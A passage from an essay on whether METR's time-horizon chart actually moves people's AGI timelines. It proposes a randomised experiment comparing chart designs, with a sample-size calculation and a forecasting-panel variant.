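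According to the same account, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. After trying the new coding agents in December, he compared the change in his profession to an earthquake. Using the tools was enough to change his tone, and he would presumably have used them even if METR had never published a chart.

People's stated reasons are limited evidence of what changed their timelines. METR's chart is public and easy to cite, while a feeling that the latest model is much better is hard to defend in an argument, so a forecaster may credit the chart with more influence than it had. People who already have short timelines are also more likely to follow METR, so a survey that found shorter timelines among those who know the chart would not show that the chart had persuaded them.

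The timing of changes in forecasts could separate some of these influences. METR often publishes a model's time horizon weeks after the model's release, when people have already used it and read about it. If Metaculus forecasts repeatedly moved just after METR published its results, the chart would be a more likely cause than the release. METR's March 2026 correction would be an even better test, because it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models while the models themselves stayed the same. But the chart gains so few points each year that other news would make the results hard to interpret.

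### An experiment with trend charts

A randomised experiment would answer the question more directly. Researchers could recruit people who don't follow AI and ask each for a timeline, such as the probability of AGI by 2028, 2030 and 2040, using the same definition of AGI throughout. They would then show each person one of eight charts of METR's data, chosen at random. The charts would differ in whether the axis is linear or log, whether the trendline is fitted to data since 2019 or since 2024, and whether there are error bars. Afterwards everyone would give their timeline again.

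The experiment would need two more groups for comparison. One would see no chart, since some people change their answers when asked twice. The other would read the doubling time and latest horizon in a sentence. If this group changed its answers as much as those who saw a chart, the effect would come from the information rather than the picture.

The sample wouldn't have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about

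$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers before and after. For a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations, comparing answers given only afterwards takes about 700 people on each side. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, 250 are enough. All eight versions can count towards each comparison, because half of them have a log axis, half have error bars and so on. The eight versions would then need about 500 people in total. Testing whether error bars matter more on a log axis than on a linear one would take about four times as many.

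People who give a timeline beforehand may stick to it to seem consistent. The researchers could ask a random half of the participants only at the end, and ask everyone again a month later to see whether any change lasts.

They should also ask when models will reach a 50% horizon of one working month. Extended from Claude Opus 4.5, the trend lines fitted to data since 2019 and since 2024 reach that horizon almost 18 months apart. If the two groups' median answers differed by nine months, readers would be adopting about half of that gap. But if their AGI dates still didn't differ, they would be accepting the trend without thinking it tells them much about AGI.

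None of this would work well on forecasters who already know the chart in detail. For them, METR could work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys its panel every month. METR could show a new model's time horizon to a random half of the panel a few days before publishing it, and the institute could ask everyone for their timelines before it is published. Both halves would have had the same chance to use the model and read the news, so a difference between their timelines would have to come from METR's number.
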